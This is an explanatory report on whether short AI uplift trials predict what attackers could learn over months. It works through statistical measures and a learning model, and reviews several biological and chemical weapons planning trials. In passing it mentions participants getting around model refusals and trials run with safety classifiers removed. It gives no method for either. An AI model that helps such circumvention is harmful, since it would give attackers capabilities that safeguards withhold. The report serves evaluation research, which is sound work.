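# How well short AI uplift trials predict what attackers could learn over months

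## What an uplift trial measures and what it leaves out

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI model than similar people can do without it. Researchers give one group the model, limit a second group to other tools, usually the internet, and set both the same task. In AI safety, researchers are interested in harmful abilities, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and they use safe tasks as stand-ins.

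Most of these trials last hours or days. An attacker could use a model for months to learn a field, practise it and correct mistakes. It is unsettled whether a short trial fairly estimates the effect of that longer use. This matters because companies and governments already rely on such trials when they decide how to release and regulate models.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement, whereas access to AI can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. The objection is fair, but the term remains in common use, and a measured uplift can be zero or negative.

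### Why developers and governments run them

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model answers on its own, is a cheaper test than an uplift trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports an eight-week laboratory trial, points out that many biology benchmarks use questions written by experts in technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the reply is wrong. A high score therefore doesn't show how much the model would help a beginner.

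*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes promises from three AI companies to track whether their models help people cause harm. OpenAI says it will track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, Anthropic whether its models "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google whether its models assist "high impact cyber attacks". OpenAI's promise explicitly compares what people can do with and without a model, and the other two make little sense without that comparison. Only an experiment with human participants can directly test whether a model gives people this kind of help.

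The UK government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) frames uplift studies as a way to assess how bad actors might use AI for real-world harm. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such studies. Seven of the 16 studies the practitioners discussed aimed in some way at worst-case misuse. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000.

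### How a trial works

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so misuse studies use stand-ins. These are often novices, people with little or no training in the field, because a common worry is that a model will make incapable attackers capable. Studies differ in how much experience they allow. Hong and colleagues admitted people with up to two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States whose ten volunteers had no such experience.

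An uplift trial randomly assigns each person to the AI group or the control group. This spreads talent, patience and prior knowledge roughly evenly between the two, so a large difference in results most likely comes from the AI. The control group keeps the internet because a real attacker would have it anyway. Without it, the measured uplift would include help that a search engine already provides.

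Before the trial starts, the researchers choose an endpoint, the result they will count, such as finishing a whole sequence of tasks. They choose it in advance because a team that measures a dozen outcomes and picks afterwards will probably find one that favours the AI group by chance.

Task framing also strongly affects what the result means. It covers what the researchers tell participants to produce, what they give them at the start and what they forbid. Some framing is unavoidable. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that researchers must restrict the possible routes to a harmful goal "in order to be able to study anything at all", but added that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

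The other choice is study length, which includes hours of work, calendar time, and the number of attempts allowed. A trial can easily be long by one of these measures and short by another. Hong and colleagues' trial ran for eight weeks and allowed unlimited attempts, but its 39 four-hour sessions come to 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. The Los Alamos task took about three days, and volunteers had two attempts. Calling one trial "long" and the other "short" obscures which of the three quantities made the difference.

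Published accounts are often vague about how long participants had. "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" asked another of the practitioners, complaining about the documents that companies publish with new models. Reporting standards have not fully solved this problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, written mainly for benchmarks. It requires developers to describe the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI capability that worries them. The attacker in its worked example is a small group with at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and about $15,000. The example does not state how many months the group has.

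Such differences make it hard to compare completed trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies from 2023 to 2026, with findings that range from no significant uplift to a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy. But the models, tasks and participants also changed from one study to the next, so readers can't isolate the effect of study length from the table.

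### Three ways to state the result

In a hypothetical trial, 60% of the people with AI and 40% of those without it reach the endpoint. Researchers can report this comparison in three ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference: success rate with AI minus success rate without | 60 − 40 | 20 points |
| Risk ratio: success rate with AI divided by success rate without | 0.60 ÷ 0.40 | 1.5 |
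| Odds ratio: odds of success with AI divided by odds without | (0.60 ÷ 0.40) ÷ (0.40 ÷ 0.60) | 2.25 |

"Odds" are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. "Risk" here means the success rate. The term comes from medicine, where the event of interest is usually a bad one.

If each group had 100 people, all three results describe the same 200 people. The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, and the gap is large when success is common, as it is here. An odds ratio of 2.25 therefore doesn't mean "more than twice as likely to succeed." When success is rare, the two ratios are nearly equal, though the percentage-point difference may be tiny.

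Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a plain ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, because it can be compared across tasks that researchers score in different units. The ratio is undefined when nobody in the control group succeeds, because the denominator is zero. They propose treating that case as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small or short trial, however, a zero can also mean that the control group ran out of time.

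### Answering a question and teaching a person

A model can help someone by answering their immediate question and by teaching them things that improve their later work. Engine repair is a harmless example that shows the difference.

A woman's lawnmower will not start. She describes the fault to a chatbot, which suggests stale fuel and a blocked carburettor and explains how to clean it. Two hours later the mower runs, while her neighbour, who has the same fault but only a search engine, is still watching videos to find the fix. A trial that ended there would correctly record uplift, nearly all of it from the chatbot answering her question.

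If both of them carry on for three months and twenty mowers, she may learn to hear when an engine is short of fuel and to feel how far a bolt will turn before the thread strips. She may also ask narrower questions and spot advice that does not fit the machine in front of her. Hardly any of this teaching had happened on the first afternoon, so there was little of it to measure. But she could instead describe each new fault to the chatbot, follow its instructions and learn little, while the neighbour, who has to work out every fault from manuals, becomes a decent mechanic. Both outcomes are consistent with the same first afternoon.

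Assisted performance is what a person achieves while the AI is available, and retained skill is what the person can still do, or judge correctly, after the AI is gone. The usual uplift trial measures assisted performance and ends without testing retained skill. The 2026 guidelines list this as a threat to validity under "insufficient follow-up". A study that measures results right after a two-hour session cannot detect whether the effect lasts for weeks, or whether any skill carries over once AI access ends. Under "short study duration", the guidelines add that an hour's experiment cannot distinguish workers who are building new skills from those becoming dependent on the tool.

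Retained skill matters even though an attacker would normally still have the AI, because a person who can judge a model's answers gets more out of the model. For example, a mechanic who knows that a suggested part will not fit saves an afternoon. For an attacker with months, the relevant measure is how well they perform with the AI at the end of that time, after whatever they have learned.

Teaching should matter most where the work depends on tacit knowledge, such as the feel of the bolt, which people gain by practice or demonstration and which is hard to put into written instructions. Romero-Severson and colleagues separate knowledge-based uplift, such as a better written plan, from "real uplift", a gain in what an unskilled person can do in an actual laboratory. Measuring real uplift also tests how far an AI system can pass on know-how that usually takes years of practice to acquire. Real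 uplift can come from answering as well as from teaching, since a model can talk someone through a manual step that the person can't repeat the next day. A laboratory trial of a few days can detect that kind of help but can hardly detect the slow growth of skill.

### The participant and the attacker

Trials also differ from real attacks in the circumstances of the people involved. Some of the differences favour the attacker and some the participant.

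| | Typical participant | Attacker with months |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Works on the set task, in set sessions | Chooses what to study and for how long |
| Failure | Has limited time, and often limited attempts, to fail and recover | Can fail repeatedly, find the cause and try again |
| Use of the model | Gets a short lesson or none | Has months to learn what to ask, and of which model |
| Plan | Must do the task as set | Can change method, or goal |
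| Materials | Receives them from the researchers | Must find and obtain them |
| Workplace | Works in a safe, equipped room | Must arrange one, and bear the danger |
| Money | Draws pay | Pays the costs |
| Secrecy | Has nothing to hide | Must hide the work from suppliers, bystanders and the company that runs the model |

Individual trials depart from this pattern. Hong and colleagues, for instance, put no cap on attempts and made participants pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. But they barred participants from reading about the tasks outside sessions and from using the model outside study hours. They paid by the hour with a bonus on completion, supplied the laboratory, and used models whose safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were off. They also barred participants from getting human advice. At Los Alamos, by contrast, an expert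 stepped in when a volunteer got stuck, which is help that few attackers could count on.

The row on use of the model concerns what specialists call elicitation, which means getting a model to give the best help it can. It deserves more attention than it usually gets in trials. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour lesson in elicitation before assigning them to groups, but they suspect that effective use takes more expertise than that. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed if given "six months to learn about GenAI".

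An uplift trial measures the difference between two groups, so a circumstance distorts the result only if it changes that difference. The attacker's advantages in the table therefore don't necessarily make trials understate uplift, and the participant's advantages don't necessarily make them overstate it. Suppose researchers give every participant in the engine trial the correct spare parts. Both groups will repair more mowers. If the chatbot would mainly have helped people identify the right part, supplying the parts hides uplift that exists outside the trial. If parts are so scarce outside the trial that neither group could repair anything, supplying them produces uplift that exists only in the trial.

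Short trials understate uplift if months with a model add far more than an afternoon does. This may happen because the person learns both the field and the tool, and can switch to whatever method the model helps with most. But the person without a model also has months to learn. If that person catches up through ordinary practice, or if the AI user relies on the model's answers and stops learning, short trials overstate the final difference between the two. Which effect is larger depends on how fast each group improves, and can be calculated from assumed learning rates for both.

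A trial cannot detect uplift on a task that nearly everyone in the control group can finish, and Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend making tasks harder for that group with extra constraints, such as limited time. This is sensible if the aim is to find out whether a model helps at all. But a time limit also means that part of the measured uplift may be a head start, which a patient attacker without AI would eventually make up.

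## How uplift should change with time, in theory

A simple model of learning illustrates how the uplift a trial finds can depend on when the trial stops and how researchers state the result. The model uses round numbers instead of measurements, so it does not estimate real uplift.

A learner must master n steps in order. Each step takes a random time that averages m weeks and follows an exponential distribution: most steps go fairly quickly, a few drag on, and someone who has already spent 20 weeks on a step is no closer to passing it than someone who began today. The chance of finishing by week T is

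1 − Σ e^(−T/m) (T/m)^k / k!, summing over k from 0 to n − 1.

Each term of the sum is the chance of having passed exactly k steps by week T, so the sum is the chance of not having finished by then. Suppose there are five steps, each averaging 10 weeks without AI and 7 with it. The average total time then falls from 50 weeks to 35.

| Week | Finished without AI | Finished with AI | Percentage-point difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
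|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14% | 0.64% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 26 | 12.3% | 31.6% | 19.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 42 | 41.0% | 71.5% | 30.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 52 | 59.4% | 86.3% | 26.9 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 156 | 99.95% | over 99.99% | under 0.1 | 1.0 | about 210 |

The risk ratio is largest at the start. A person needs luck at all five steps to finish in eight weeks, and AI improves the chances at each one, so the gains multiply. In the first days the ratio is close to (10/7)^5, or almost 6, although AI shortens each step by only 30%. The ratio then falls towards 1 as slower people finish. The percentage-point difference is tiny at the start and the end, and peaks in week 42. A trial that stopped at week 8 would therefore overstate the one-year uplift as a ratio and understate it as a difference in points.

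By week 156, the odds ratio has climbed to about 210, even though an observer would see no difference between the two groups. This is because the ratio also compares the few people in each group who have still not finished.

Only the speed-up stays constant here. At any point, the AI group has progressed as far as the unaided group will have after 10/7 of that time, so its lead grows from about three weeks at week 8 to about 22 weeks at week 52.

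Now suppose a trial has 75 people in each group and stops at week 8, when Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial stopped. The expected number of completions is 0.1 without AI and 0.5 with it. There is a 56% chance that nobody in either group finishes, even though this AI raises the chance of finishing within a year by 27 percentage points. The first step is more informative, because about 41 people without AI and 51 with it would have passed it by then.

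Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their pilot that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because the context varies too much. They would rather describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. Rare completions are a separate reason to look beyond the final endpoint, but researchers can still use statistics by counting the steps participants complete.

### How people actually learn

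In the model, people advance in jumps, and records of individuals partly support this. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 individual curves from four cognitive tasks, each with 500 measurements. Separate curves joined end to end fitted individuals significantly better than the single smooth curve of shrinking gains that psychologists usually use to describe practice. At a join, performance typically dipped briefly and then rose above its old level, so a trial that ends during a dip measures the learner at a temporary low. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research in neuroscience, reports that many animals also go from naive to expert rapidly, which group averages hide.

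A slow start is also realistic for at least one physical skill. *Initial development of skill with a reversed bicycle* followed people learning to ride a bicycle whose steering works backwards. They improved slowly at first, and some then improved quickly over the next sessions. An S-shaped curve fitted the distances they rode better than a curve that rises fastest at the beginning, with a typical error of 1.30 metres compared with 2.25 metres. Measurements from the slow phase alone would have suggested that these people were hardly learning.

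Extending a short trial's average curve into later months is also risky because averaging can change the curve's shape. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes Heathcote and colleagues' analysis of 475 people in 24 skill experiments. An exponential curve fitted more than 80% of the individual cases better than a power law did, but a power law fitted better when people's results were averaged. The exponential here describes a person's gradual improvement, not the waiting times in the model above. *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* explains that on an exponential curve, each attempt closes the same share of the remaining room for improvement, for example 20%, while on a power law that share keeps shrinking. A researcher who fitted a power law to eight weeks of group averages could therefore predict a long period of slow improvement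 that few of the individuals would show.

The model's assumption that everyone learns at the same average speed is harder to defend, though studies of school subjects give it some support. Koedinger and colleagues reported in 2023 that students start at very different levels but improve at very similar rates with each opportunity to practise. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* found the same among more than 15,000 users of a mathematics tutoring program, though it warns that the statistical method is new and gives some imprecise estimates. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found nearly parallel learning curves among chemistry students.

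Progress in hands-on work may vary more from person to person. In *Patterns of Skills Acquisition in Anesthesiologists During Simulated Interscalene Block Training*, doctors practised a nerve block on a cadaver. The best learners improved consistently, even when they started at a low level, while the worst started slowly and improved little.

When some people learn much faster than others, an early result can mostly reflect what AI does for the fastest participants. Suppose one learner in ten is three times as fast as the rest. These fast learners then make up nearly 90% of the unaided people who finish by week 8, and the risk ratio at that date is 2.9, compared with 4.5 if everyone learned at the same speed.

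### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one thing in the original model. Each cell shows the share finished without AI, followed by the share finished with it.

| Change | Week 8 | Week 52 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% / 0.64% | 59% / 86% | 100% / 100% |
| AI cuts the first step from 10 weeks to 1 and leaves the other four at 10 | 0.14% / 0.62% | 59% / 75% | 100% / 100% |
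| 30% of unaided learners can never pass one step | 0.10% / 0.64% | 42% / 86% | 70% / 100% |
| Wrong advice costs each AI user six weeks | 0.14% / 0.001% | 59% / 78% | 100% / 100% |
| About 2% of those still working give up each week | 0.12% / 0.56% | 30% / 48% | 40% / 52% |
| A better AI arrives at week 26 and cuts each step to 4 weeks | 0.14% / 0.64% | 59% / 97% | 100% / 100% |

**The AI helps only with the first step.** At week 8, no trial of realistic size could distinguish this AI from one that speeds up every step. After a year, its users lead by 15 percentage points instead of 27. The short trial again overstates the later risk ratio (4.4 against 1.3) and understates the later difference in percentage points. A trial that counts only the first step instead overstates that difference. By week 8, nearly every AI user has passed the first step, against 55% of the others, which is a lead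 of 45 points. The lead in completing the whole sequence never exceeds 18 points.

Help that gives learners only a head start is plausible, at least for simple skills. In *The Curve of Learning With and Without Instructions*, van Maanen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that instructions gave people a head start but no lasting advantage in learning which response went with which signal. They suggest this may depend on how complex the skill is.

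Early help could slow people down later. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated assistant, in which skill development was more closely related to how much independent reasoning people kept doing while they had the assistant than to how often they asked for help. In the model, if rushing the first step made each later step take 12.25 weeks instead of 10, the AI users' average finishing time would return to 50 weeks.

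**Learners who get stuck.** If AI gets people past a step that some could never pass alone, the gap in success rates between people with and without AI never closes. The gap is 0.5 percentage points at week 8 and 45 at one year, and it eventually settles at 30, so a short trial badly understates it. The risk ratio still falls, from 6.4 at week 8 to 1.4 in the long run. The ratio alone would therefore make the AI seem less useful every month, even though it makes the task possible for nearly a third of people.

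Education researchers call getting stuck "wheel spinning", usually defined as ten practice opportunities without three correct answers in a row. Wan and Beck (2015), in *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*, cite earlier findings that 31% of student-skill pairs in one tutoring system and 38% in another met this definition. In their own data, students with the weakest grasp of the prerequisites got stuck 50% of the time, and those with the strongest 10%. But a measure built from two randomly chosen other skills predicted wheel spinning about as well as prerequisite performance did, so the real cause may be general ability or effort rather than missing groundwork.

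The share of people who are stuck depends heavily on how "stuck" is defined. *Early detection of wheel spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared two definitions on three datasets and got figures from 0.56% to 24.2%. Some students whom the ten-attempt rule labels as stuck master the skill soon afterwards. Similarly, an eight-week trial can't distinguish someone who needs twelve weeks from someone who will never succeed.

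AI may also fail to help the people who are stuck. The framework in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, predicts little benefit for learners so far behind that a problem overwhelms them even when it is broken into smaller questions. If the same 30% are stuck with or without AI, then at every date the risk ratio is the same as if no one were stuck, and the difference in percentage points is 30% smaller.

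**Wrong advice** is the case in which a short trial can get the direction of uplift wrong. If bad advice delays each AI user once, by six weeks, and AI otherwise speeds up every step as before, the AI group is behind until week 20 and ahead after that. A trial ending at week 8 would understate later uplift on every measure, and the reported uplift would be negative if anyone had finished by then.

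If the bad advice concerns the last step, a trial that counts only early steps will miss the lost time and overstate the lead at the end. Repeated errors reduce the benefit more than a single one does, and losing three weeks at every step would eliminate it.

**Giving up.** When people can quit, faster learners have less time to quit before they succeed, so a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. If both groups quit at the same rate, the difference in success rates is 0.4 percentage points at week 8, 18 at one year and 12 eventually. The short trial understates the eventual difference and, as before, overstates the risk ratio, which falls from 4.5 to 1.3.

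AI could also change how readily people quit. If AI users quit at 1% a week instead of 2%, 71% of them eventually finish, compared with 40% of unaided people. If they quit at just under 2.9% a week, they eventually finish no more often than unaided people, and at 4% only 29% finish. Yet at week 8, AI users quitting at 4% a week would still be about four times as likely as unaided people to have finished. A short trial of such an AI would therefore overstate the eventual risk ratio and show a small percentage-point gain instead of the eventual 11-point loss.

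*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people in all. In two of them, people solved fraction problems for about 15 minutes and could skip any problem without penalty. People with an AI assistant skipped fewer problems than the control group while they had it. But after the researchers removed it without warning, the AI group skipped 20% of the remaining problems and the control group 11%. A replication found 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People in the replication who had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped 13%, but they had chosen to use it that way, so asking for answers may not be why they skipped more.

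An attacker who keeps access to the model should benefit from the extra persistence. The later loss matters if the company cuts off that access, or during manual steps where the model helps little. Fifteen minutes of work on fractions is weak evidence for either effect over a year.

The same experiments show how losing participants can distort a comparison. Liu and colleagues at first excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and 6 of 191 from the AI group, probably because weak participants could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the replication, the researchers tested people for exclusion before anyone had AI, and also made what the two groups saw on screen similar. The control group's lead on the final unaided problems fell from 17 points to 6. An uplift trial that analyses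 only the people who stay to the end risks the same error. If weak learners without AI leave while weak AI users stay, the control group looks better than it is and the trial understates uplift.

**If the AI improves during the year**, the eight-week result is unchanged, but the one-year difference grows from 27 percentage points to 38. The short trial then understates the difference by more than in the original model. It still overstates the risk ratio, but by slightly less, because the one-year ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.6. Even a perfect AI could not raise that ratio above 1.7, because 59% of the control group finishes within the year.

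A longer trial doesn't automatically solve this problem. *StudentBench* (2026), which compared AI and human tutors for a graduate admissions exam, measured only immediate gains. One reason it gives is that AI tutors can go out of date before a study of long-term retention is published. A year-long trial that used the same model throughout would understate what an attacker could do by switching to each new release.

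### Observations that would tell the cases apart

The most useful record is the date each participant passes each step. If AI speeds up every step, the AI group's average lead grows by three weeks per step. If it helps only with the first, the lead is nine weeks after that step and stays there. Some of this difference would be visible at eight weeks, when 32% of AI users would have passed two steps if AI helped throughout, and 50% if it had cut the first step to a week, although the two groups' completion rates are almost identical. *Twelve Tips for using Learning Curves in Health Professions Education Research* recommends making the rate of learning the main outcome wherever possible, instead of a single test at the end. Only about half of the studies that use learning curves do so.

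If some unaided learners are permanently stuck, the share of the control group that has passed a given step will level off while people are still trying. Early mistakes give some indication of who these learners are. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a simple model using only the share of correct answers after four steps identified 77% of the students who counted as stuck. Of the students it flagged, 94% did count as stuck. Giving AI to people who have stopped progressing and seeing whether they pass would provide better evidence.

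Researchers need to know when a participant acted on wrong advice and when they noticed it was wrong. A single serious mistake delays the AI group by a fixed number of weeks, after which its faster pace shows, while frequent mistakes slow every step. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest studying how AI changes novices' reactions to errors.

To account for quitting, researchers would have to record when each participant quit, at which step and why, and still count the people who quit in their group's total. To separate the effect of a better model from that of a more skilled user, they would have to keep a randomly chosen part of the AI group on the old model after the new one arrives.

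## Trials of written plans and test questions lasting hours or days

In many uplift trials, participants only draft a plan or answer test questions, without handling anything dangerous, and their work is graded by experts or against an answer key. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an early trial by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reported another ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Anthropic has since tested several of its own models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) described a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues,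 2026) described one by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

| Trial | Participants | Time allowed | Work they handed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, RAND | 15 teams of three | Up to 80 hours each, over seven weeks | A full attack plan |
| OpenAI | 50 biology experts and 50 students | One session of up to 5 hours | Answers to five separate research tasks |
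| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Up to two days | A plan for acquiring a biological weapon |
| Amazon and Nemesys | 527 people with limited training | 6 hours, plus 4 on a second day for one group | An attack plan, stage by stage |
| Zhang and colleagues, Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 novices | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Test answers or computer code |

### Two early trials found little or no uplift

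RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023, so their results are out of date. Their designs are still useful because the two trials gave participants very different amounts of time.

In a RAND study, twelve teams of researchers planned attacks in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an AI model. Four biologists and four security experts rated each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9, and RAND combined the ratings into one score. Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

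With only twelve teams, the trial could have detected only a large effect. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Three additional teams, not included in the p-value, also had AI. Two of them knew little about biology or AI and came last and third from last among all 15. The third was skilled at getting around AI safeguards and had the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success on the biology to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model. But the experts didn't discuss its plan jointly, as they did the other plans, whose scores fell by more than half a point on average after discussion. The same reduction would have put it behind the best of the twelve main teams, which scored 5.11.

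Eighty hours over seven weeks is about eleven hours a week, and about half the 156 hours in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. It is still far more time than the other four trials allowed for a single piece of work, so a shortage of time doesn't explain RAND's result. The long schedule may even have reduced an early advantage for the teams with AI. One team said that its model saved time but offered nothing not already in the literature, and seven weeks is long enough for a team without AI to find the same papers. A simpler explanation is that the models gave little useful help. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. A team with the other model found that the longer they used it, the more of its claims they had to check.

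OpenAI gave half of its participants GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and lost time trying to get round its refusals. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though it notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without that correction. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

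The five-hour limit in OpenAI's trial affected hardly anyone, since 98 of the 100 participants finished and the median time was about three hours. OpenAI lists the limit as a weakness because attackers face no such limit, but more hours for the same questions would probably have changed little. People stop when they think an answer is complete, and a beginner who has missed a step has no reason to keep looking. Researchers who want to measure what extra time adds therefore need tasks that take longer to complete.

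The tasks also gave people little chance to build on what they learned, because each concerned a different process and a different organism. This was a sensible precaution to prevent anyone from combining the answers into a usable whole. OpenAI also put the tasks in random order to even out any improvement during the session. Because of that random order, researchers could compare the AI group's lead on people's first task with its lead on their fifth, as a small test of whether AI users improve faster.

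OpenAI suggested several possible reasons why its conclusion differed from RAND's, including its much shorter sessions, its larger sample and its experts' use of an unrestricted model. The two trials differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both studies were too limited to count as conclusive. This is fair, because both could have missed a moderate effect.

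### Anthropic's trials found larger gains in two days

Anthropic asked contractors to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

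The 2025 trial appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety document published with those models. The Amazon–Nemesys paper lists the trial's results as uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues note that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safety rules, so a trial of at most two days influenced how the company released the model.

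A ratio of scores depends heavily on how far the control group gets in the time allowed. If a plan can score at most 100%, a ratio of 2.53 is only possible when the control group averages below about 40%. If that group doubled its score with another month of work while the AI group's score stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. It would fall less if the AI group used the month to correct its own mistakes. A trial with one deadline can't show which would happen, and groups of 8 to 10 people are too small to measure even the two-day ratio precisely.

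*RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from a later virology trial. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in a condition labelled "agentic Mythos Preview" ("agentic" usually means a model can carry out many steps by itself). The ratio is again about 2.5, but the task was different from the 2025 one, so the similar ratio doesn't mean that uplift stayed the same.

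The later trial also counted critical failures, or serious errors in the work. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. This count is more useful than the overall score for predicting what months of work would add, because it indicates how much remains to be corrected. An attacker with time could fix four errors if they could find them.

### Writing a plan and revising one

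Amazon and Nemesys separated help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Participants worked on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Each field had three groups of 35 to 49 people:

| Group | First day, 6 hours | Second day, 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan without AI | Revised that plan with AI |
| B | Wrote a plan without AI | Did not return |
| C | Wrote a plan with AI | Did not return |

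The researchers compared group C's first-day plans with those of groups A and B to estimate "generative uplift", or how much AI helps in writing a plan from scratch. They compared group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans to estimate "revisionist uplift", or how much AI helps in revising one. Experts marked each plan without knowing which ones involved AI. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the scale and appear in both comparisons.

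Only the radiological plans met this standard. Chemical plans revised with AI improved on operational matters, such as avoiding detection, but showed no technical gain. In at least one field, writing plans and revising them produced statistically significant changes in opposite directions. Amazon responded by training the model against the radiological misuse the trial had revealed, and the new version stayed below the thresholds when Amazon repeated the test.

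The revision comparison has a serious weakness because group B never came back, so nobody revised a plan without AI. Group A's gain therefore combines the effect of AI with the effects of four more hours of work and a fresh look at an old draft. People can often improve a plan with extra time and a fresh look alone, so the comparison probably overstates what AI adds to revision.

The published ratings allow a rough check on how much this matters. Experts estimated the chance that each plan would deliver its weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, its smuggled material. The table compares plans people wrote with AI in six hours to plans people revised with AI, after ten hours in total.

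| Field | Technical experts: written with AI | Technical experts: revised with AI | Operational experts: written with AI | Operational experts: revised with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| Biological | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

Both groups of writers had AI, so access to AI can't by itself explain why the operational experts preferred the revised plans in three fields. The extra hours are an obvious possible reason, though thinking through a plan alone before asking for help might also have mattered. But four more hours made almost no difference to the technical ratings in three fields, and in the radiological field the revised plans rated well below those that people wrote with AI from the start. Perhaps people stuck with flawed ideas from the first day.

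The overall verdict is more reliable than the revision figures because it required a gain in both comparisons, and the comparison of first-day plans doesn't have this flaw. The extra day alone therefore can't explain the radiological finding, but it might explain the chemical gain in revision. Amazon could have separated the effect of AI from that of the extra day by bringing half of group B back to revise without AI. This is worth doing because an attacker with months would spend much more time revising plans than writing first drafts.

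### How the AI advantage changed within a session

The Scale AI–SecureBio trial tested novices on biology questions, laboratory troubleshooting problems and computer tasks. People without AI got about 5% of answers right, and people with AI got a little over 17%, or about 3.5 times that share. The paper's abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, which were about 1 to 19 without AI and 1 to 4.6 with it.

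Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes, so the researchers could track the AI advantage over time. On most tests, scores with AI rose during the session, while scores without it stayed largely flat. Scale AI says in its summary that the advantage often grew the longer people worked and that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. Stopping after half an hour would have understated the final advantage on these tests.

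This pattern matches the early weeks of the learning model described above, in which the percentage-point difference grows before it shrinks. It doesn't establish that the gap keeps growing for months. Participants were timed on each question separately, then moved on to another. They could also stop early if they had made no progress since the last checkpoint. If the later averages include only those still working, part of the change may be due to differences between those who stayed and those who stopped.

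The scoring may also have hidden some progress by the control group. Several tests asked people to select every correct statement, and an answer counted only if the whole selection was right. Someone could spend an hour ruling out wrong options and still score zero. On those tests the researchers also counted how many changes each answer needed to be correct. AI users were ahead on that measure too at every checkpoint, so their lead is real. But people who make little progress in 90 minutes with a search engine could still do much better after three months with textbooks.

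Novices with AI beat biology experts without AI on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the virology test, for example, the novices scored 0.277 and the experts 0.222, but the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The result doesn't show that AI makes a novice as good as an expert who has the same amount of time.

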